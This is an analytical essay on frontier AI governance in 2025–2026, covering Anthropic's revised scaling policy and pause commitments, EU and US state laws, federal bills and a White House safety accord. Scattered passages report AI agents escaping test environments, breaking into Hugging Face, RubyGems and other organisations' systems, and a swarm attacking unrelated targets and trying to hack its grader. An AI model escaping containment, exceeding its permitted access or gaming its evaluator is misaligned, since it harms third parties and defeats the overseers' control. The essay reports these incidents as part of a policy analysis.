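In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic said the dangers came mainly from users who got around the safeguards, not from stolen weights. That is plausible, but the company relaxed the rule just before it had to comply with it.

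Anthropic's policy did improve safety practice. Opus 4 came out with classifiers against biological misuse and tighter security than earlier models had. Anthropic says the policy worked as a "forcing function" because a public requirement made several teams finish work that commercial priorities might otherwise have pushed aside. Anthropic never announced a pause under either version of the policy, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise to pause when doing so was expensive.

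### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, cites a "collective action problem". It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

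Anthropic therefore divided its policy in two. One part contains the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its rivals do. The other describes the measures the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

This reasoning underlies the first table of payoffs, in which a developer that waits alone gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise in anticipation of a conflict, before it had lost anything by pausing.

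The argument depends on whether a pause by Anthropic would change what its rivals do. It is hard to fault if they would carry on exactly as before, but they are partly chasing the leader. Dario Amodei, the company's head, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead "accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader's pause might take some pressure off the companies behind it. A pause by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also warn governments much more convincingly than an essay.

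The claim about safety research also has limits. A company that stopped training larger models could still study the ones it had, but it would lose access to the newest systems and, over time, probably some of its revenue and staff. The loss depends on how long the pause lasts, and the policy doesn't distinguish between a month and several years.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the current policy contains commitments to hold back only if rivals do the same or are clearly behind. The two that involve a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

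| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
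| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unproven | No delay |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers the case that the other three rows leave out. This is also the case a race is most likely to produce. If three developers are about to reach the threshold, and two have excellent safeguards but the third has poor ones, Anthropic has not promised to delay.

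The first promise can also lapse because Anthropic keeps it. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, and once one of them gets close, Anthropic no longer has to wait.

A conditional promise makes sense in the assurance game, because each developer wants to wait only if the others will. It helps rivals that are already careful stay careful, but it doesn't help others become careful. If two close competitors with weak safeguards both adopted Anthropic's appendix, both could continue development without breaking their promises.

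The standard of evidence makes the commitments harder to trigger. In the earlier example, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would wait. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about every relevant competitor, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies. A rival that kept its good safeguards secret would count as unproven.

Anthropic does have some duties when a careless rival is close. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. The trust is meant to represent the public interest, but the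 founders and employees together can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's public share-offering document by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026).

Anthropic can also pause when it hasn't promised to. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made this explicit, and version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its list of versions. Rivals learn very little from this freedom to pause, however, because every company already has it.

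### Was the new version a retreat?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended the rewrite, arguing that it lowered no existing safeguard and that new risk reports make the company more open. The text supports the first point, since Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. It gave up a promise about future models.

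Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and has let outside reviewers see private versions. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

Anthropic also sets itself dated goals in a public roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but a dated goal is easier to check than a promise to invest in safety.

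GovAI gave the new version a mixed review. It also noted that laws in California, New York and the EU have built on company frameworks, so omissions from the best-known framework may matter to more than one company.

Mowshowitz is more critical. He concluded from the October share documents that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to slow frontier AI development except let in outside evaluators. By his reading, the company's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, Anthropic has a commercial goal of reaching the same threshold that is supposed to make it most cautious.

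Amodei answers that Anthropic can pull the industry towards better practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this often works, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race as well as to adopt better practices.

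The spread of the frameworks supports both men's views. Eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety policy, but no company slowed development because of its policy.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Google DeepMind also included an escape clause in its February 2025 framework. It warned that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant company adopts them, and said its own use of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. It didn't specify which companies were relevant or what would happen if they declined.

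OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more precise. It allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

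Both clauses appeared within six months of Anthropic's second version, which had a broader escape clause. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have faced the same incentives and received similar legal advice.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's current appendix differ in practice when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's 2025 text kept its requirements in force until the company confirmed that a competitor had released something dangerous. Anthropic's appendix requires the company to delay only when it has good evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Since developers usually know little about one another's unreleased models, OpenAI's rule was stricter in the most common situation, at least on paper.

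### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic's promises about delay all depend on its threshold for automated AI research, which it has had trouble defining. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant twice the progress in what AI can do, not twice the output of each researcher. Version 3.4 requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling compared with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. (A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.)

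Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher threshold than doubling productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

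*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to triple the rate of progress. It uses a simple model in which progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of progress takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, puts the speed-up actually needed at perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. This warning would therefore come only after AI had already transformed the work it is supposed to warn about.

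In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. The central estimate there was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

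In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its own threshold by then.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

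The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It is also a weaker guide to messy work with no clear right answer. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is respectable, but it illustrates a problem from the models of racing. Rivals needed to know how fast Anthropic was improving to tell whether it had reached its threshold, but that kind of information might also make them race harder.

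Anthropic changed its position within days. Early in November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. METR's review may have prompted the change, but so may the law, since a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document.

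Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy called for detailed logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble, as well as regular tests of its models' behaviour and ambitious research on security. It also called for a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report covering a model past the threshold. A delay would be compulsory only if no competitor was close or if every close competitor had strong safeguards. OpenAI was competing so closely that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence for the first condition, and the second would have required strong evidence about OpenAI's precautions.

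Anthropic held back a little anyway. On 30 November it announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to research how to make future models more capable. It called this an experiment. It was also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei still described a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In October the company had already promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

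Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Six waits would then total 84 days, and Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model during each one.

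The six-week delay is more substantial. If Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, it has slowed down in the strict sense without waiting for a rival to do the same. But outsiders must rely on the company's own account of the original date, and its researchers can keep improving their algorithms during the delay. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

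## When voluntary codes are backed by law

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no law required the promise. The EU, California and New York now attach legal duties to safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Companies still write most of each framework, but a regulator can fine them over the framework's contents or for failing to follow it.

### A code companies can refuse and a duty they can't

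The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how strong the protection must be.

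A code of practice from July 2025 supplies that detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance in some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that has signed can withdraw at any time, but its duties under the Act remain.

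*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it doesn't guarantee that a company meets its legal obligations.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code's safety and security chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. At least once before putting such a model on the EU market, a signatory must:

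1. identify the model's systemic risks, which always include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation
2. analyse each risk, partly by testing the model
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set out and justified in its framework
4. if they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again.

A signatory can go ahead with a model only after judging its risks acceptable. Companies promised much the same in Seoul, and they still choose the criteria for acceptable risk. But under the code they must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting or changing it, with a record of what changed and why. They must also keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art", so a company that doesn't update its framework as others find better methods could fall below the standard.

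The chapter also requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. The AI Office therefore learns roughly how fast each signatory expects to advance. Rivals don't see these estimates, which therefore give them no new reason to race. But rivals also gain little confidence in one another, since signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

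### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral signed despite having missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. The list contains no Chinese developer.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. Its refusal makes little difference to the race, because the two chapters it rejected deal with transparency and copyright.

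Meta did not sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He may be right about some of the details, and a company that agrees with him can try to comply with the Act in its own way, but Meta must still comply if it offers its models in the EU.

### What the AI Office has done

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

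The EU postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models started on time, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

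Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it discover breaches that a company's own documents don't mention.

Its hardest case so far began with two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission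 asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers these incidents. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is built around placing products on the market. If the duties apply only once a model is on the market, the EU would have little power over it during the months before release, when its developer is already using it to get ahead of competitors.

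In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI never filed the report the Act required. By late November the office had announced no fine and taken no model off the market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests. They also wanted the EU itself to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare.

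The EU's AI Office could take up to ten years to impose a fine under draft rules described in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The office would initially have five years, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to the ten-year limit. The extra time would help it finish a difficult case, but a fine that arrives after several more generations of models will do less to deter a rushed release.

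### How frameworks became state law

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some of the harm their models caused. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on publication instead of liability and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

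Under SB 53, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they define and test for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use and how they protect their model weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators had. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

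New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the passed version went further than California's SB 53 because it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee large developers.

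| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sets the safety standard | The company, but the AI Office can reject it | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
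| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

The state laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. If a model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

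SB 53 has already produced one public dispute over compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking skills. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No fine seems to have followed. New York's law has not taken effect, so the state can't yet penalise anyone under it.

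That dispute was about what OpenAI had meant by its own words because both state laws mainly require companies to keep their own promises. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety that those promises must meet. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, since a vague or modest framework is harder to violate. A company can also put its ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce. GovAI points out that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy need not change the document that California enforces.

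The state laws improve on the Seoul commitments in coverage, because a large developer can't avoid publishing a framework by declining to sign. They also make it illegal for a developer to mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that frontier regulation should rest on published frameworks. Nobody has settled who decides whether a framework is good enough.

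### If a developer weakens its framework

Suppose a developer's framework says it will not release a model with dangerous biological skills unless the model's safeguards withstand 40 hours of attack by expert testers. Testers break its new model's safeguards after only 12 hours. A rival is about to launch, so the developer lowers the requirement to 10 hours on 3 May 2027 and releases the model on 17 May.

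In California, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, by 2 June, so the public might not learn of the change until 16 days after the release. If the developer meets that deadline and has not lied, the state appears to have no case, because the model complied with the framework in force when it was released. The attorney general could seek a fine if the developer had released the model before changing the rule, hidden the change or misrepresented it. New York could do much the same under the RAISE Act, but neither state could make the developer restore the 40 hours.

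If the developer has signed the EU code, it must give the AI Office the new framework and the reasons for the change by 10 May, a week before the release. A rival's imminent launch would be a poor reason under a code that requires state-of-the-art methods. The office could demand an explanation, test the model, require better safeguards and, if necessary, order the model off the European market. But the developer doesn't need advance approval, and a week is very little time for 36 people to assess a frontier model. The release would probably go ahead, and any penalty would come later.

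The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year, and launching a month early raises that month's revenue by 5 per cent, or about $42 million. The largest EU fine would be $300 million. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the expected cost is $30 million, which is less than the gain. At the same odds, California's expected penalty for a single violation is $100,000. If Europe provides a fifth of revenue, six months without sales there would cost $1 billion, or an expected $100 million at the same odds, which is more than the gain. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the power to remove a model may deter a developer more than the power to fine it.

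### Washington and the states

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws for most of its term, arguing that a patchwork of rules burdens companies and helps China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

By the summer of 2026 the debate had shifted to what the federal government should offer in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required audits by government-licensed organisations, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

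Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. Gizmodo reported that Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" because it would replace state powers with federal safeguards that didn't yet exist. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

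Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, called it unusually promising. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked for more: binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and no limit on stronger state laws (ARI 2026).

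The latest bills move towards the coalition's position. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Outside bodies would assess models, with no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version |
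| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff's bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would give a regulator a direct way to slow a developer down. The regulator could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. It could also require human oversight of AI research. Most of the measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately.

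None of the bills is close to passing. In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce whatever hasn't passed. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then control the agenda, but Trump could veto a bill.

### Does the race just move elsewhere?

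A common objection to all these laws is that each binds only part of the world. If the EU or California makes careful development expensive, companies could train their models elsewhere, and developers in other countries could overtake those that comply. This is the same problem as that of the third developer, except that who is bound depends on a government's jurisdiction.

The usual reply is that a large market can regulate companies far beyond its borders. The AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid it by moving training to Texas. When making separate versions of a product is expensive, companies often apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Most leading American developers signed the code, which supports this reply. But there is also evidence for the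 objection, because Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

The reply is probably stronger for safety practice than for speed. A developer can't easily limit its protections against weight theft to Europe, and it has little reason to ignore the results of a safety test when it launches in America. But it can choose a different release date for each market. It might release a model in the United States at once and in the EU a month later, keeping its lead over its rivals.

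The EU also can't use market access to influence a Chinese developer that sells only in China, and it has much less leverage over a company that keeps its best model in-house to build the next one. California at least requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, but it can't make them stop using them.

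## The 2026 White House accord and proposals to limit the pace of AI

With no federal AI law, the US government again relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to check their own models and to have outsiders review those checks, but they accepted no limit on how fast they could develop AI. That autumn, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed such limits for the whole industry.

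### A summer of break-ins

In the months before the accord, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its own members for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" scoring it.

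Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Other developers had similar problems. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

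On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the attacks. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. If that account is right, haste contributed to the incident, much as the models of racing would predict.

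In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### What the six companies promised

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

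1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

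The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) identifies Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as the chief architect. The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping a few days earlier. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch at which the companies agreed to it, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The companies therefore largely wrote their own obligations, which may explain why they agreed so quickly.

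Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024. Their refusal to sign weakens the accord only if their models are close enough to those of the leading developers to affect what those developers do. No Chinese developer signed either, which is harder to dismiss because American companies and officials often give Chinese competition as a reason to hurry.

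Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but no one announced a way to enforce it. When asked about misuse of AI, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to treat a broken corporate promise as deception.

Those involved also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, celebrated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets Sacks's remark as declaring that the goal had been achieved.

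### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In October it told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

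On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with all six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated roadmap for its technical safeguards |
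| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for those safeguards into force, and try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check on compliance |

These dates make the accord much more specific, and deadlines seem to matter, since several companies published their frameworks just before the Seoul deadline. But the accord's dates mostly specify when a company must appoint people or write documents. Each company still decides what its minimum standards contain, and none of the five steps is a condition for releasing a model.

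The accord's largest gap is that it sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years, release several new models in the meantime and still have kept its promise. Even if the auditor found a serious problem in the first month, the accord calls only for the company to fix it, with no time limit and no duty to hold the model back until then.

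Outsiders will be able to see part of this. A company has to announce its roadmap and will probably want people to know that it has hired an auditor, but the findings go to a committee of the board, and none of the four commitments is a promise to publish them. A rival would learn that an audit was under way but not whether the company had passed, so in an assurance game it would have little reason to be more confident in that company.

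The consequences of a breach depend on the president. After the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a company might take a promise to this White House more seriously than the wording requires. But those controls didn't punish a broken promise, so companies have no reason to think that such penalties depend on whether they keep their promises. The president also has political ties to some of the companies he would have to punish. The Straits Times reported that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

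### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord doesn't define independence or set qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, and customers and regulators would have trouble telling which was more rigorous. An auditor might agree to examine only a narrow set of risks, for example, or might have helped design the controls it was judging.

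Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of their work. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The gap she identifies is real, but her interest is a reason for caution about the remedy. Accreditation rules based on financial and cybersecurity audits could exclude small research groups such as METR, which have more experience of testing models for dangerous behaviour.

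She partly concedes this. She writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and audit firms know how to examine a company's governance and evidence, but neither background is enough for every part of the job. One answer would be to require both. The harder problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, whatever its background, and can hire a more agreeable one the following year.

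The task force may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That organisation might set the qualifications for auditors. Developers would then write the rules for the people who audit them, unless the government kept some control over those rules.

Anthropic has offered evaluators more than the accord requires. In his September essay, Amodei commits the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can report incidents and check whether it follows its own safety practices. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Evaluators with year-round access could notice a shortcut that an annual audit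 would miss, though Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

### The case for a voluntary accord

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president presented the accord as evidence that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to police them. Johnson added that technical progress had made the ideas in an earlier House task force report obsolete, and that consensus in Congress was hard to reach.

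The same reasoning favours a company accord over waiting for an international agreement. If dangerous agents are months away, as Amodei fears, imperfect controls this winter could do more good than excellent ones in 2030. The signatories went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, with deadlines two months later. The Council of Europe's AI treaty has been open for signature since 2024 and is still not in force. The Straits Times reported that Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety, but negotiating and ratifying one could take years.

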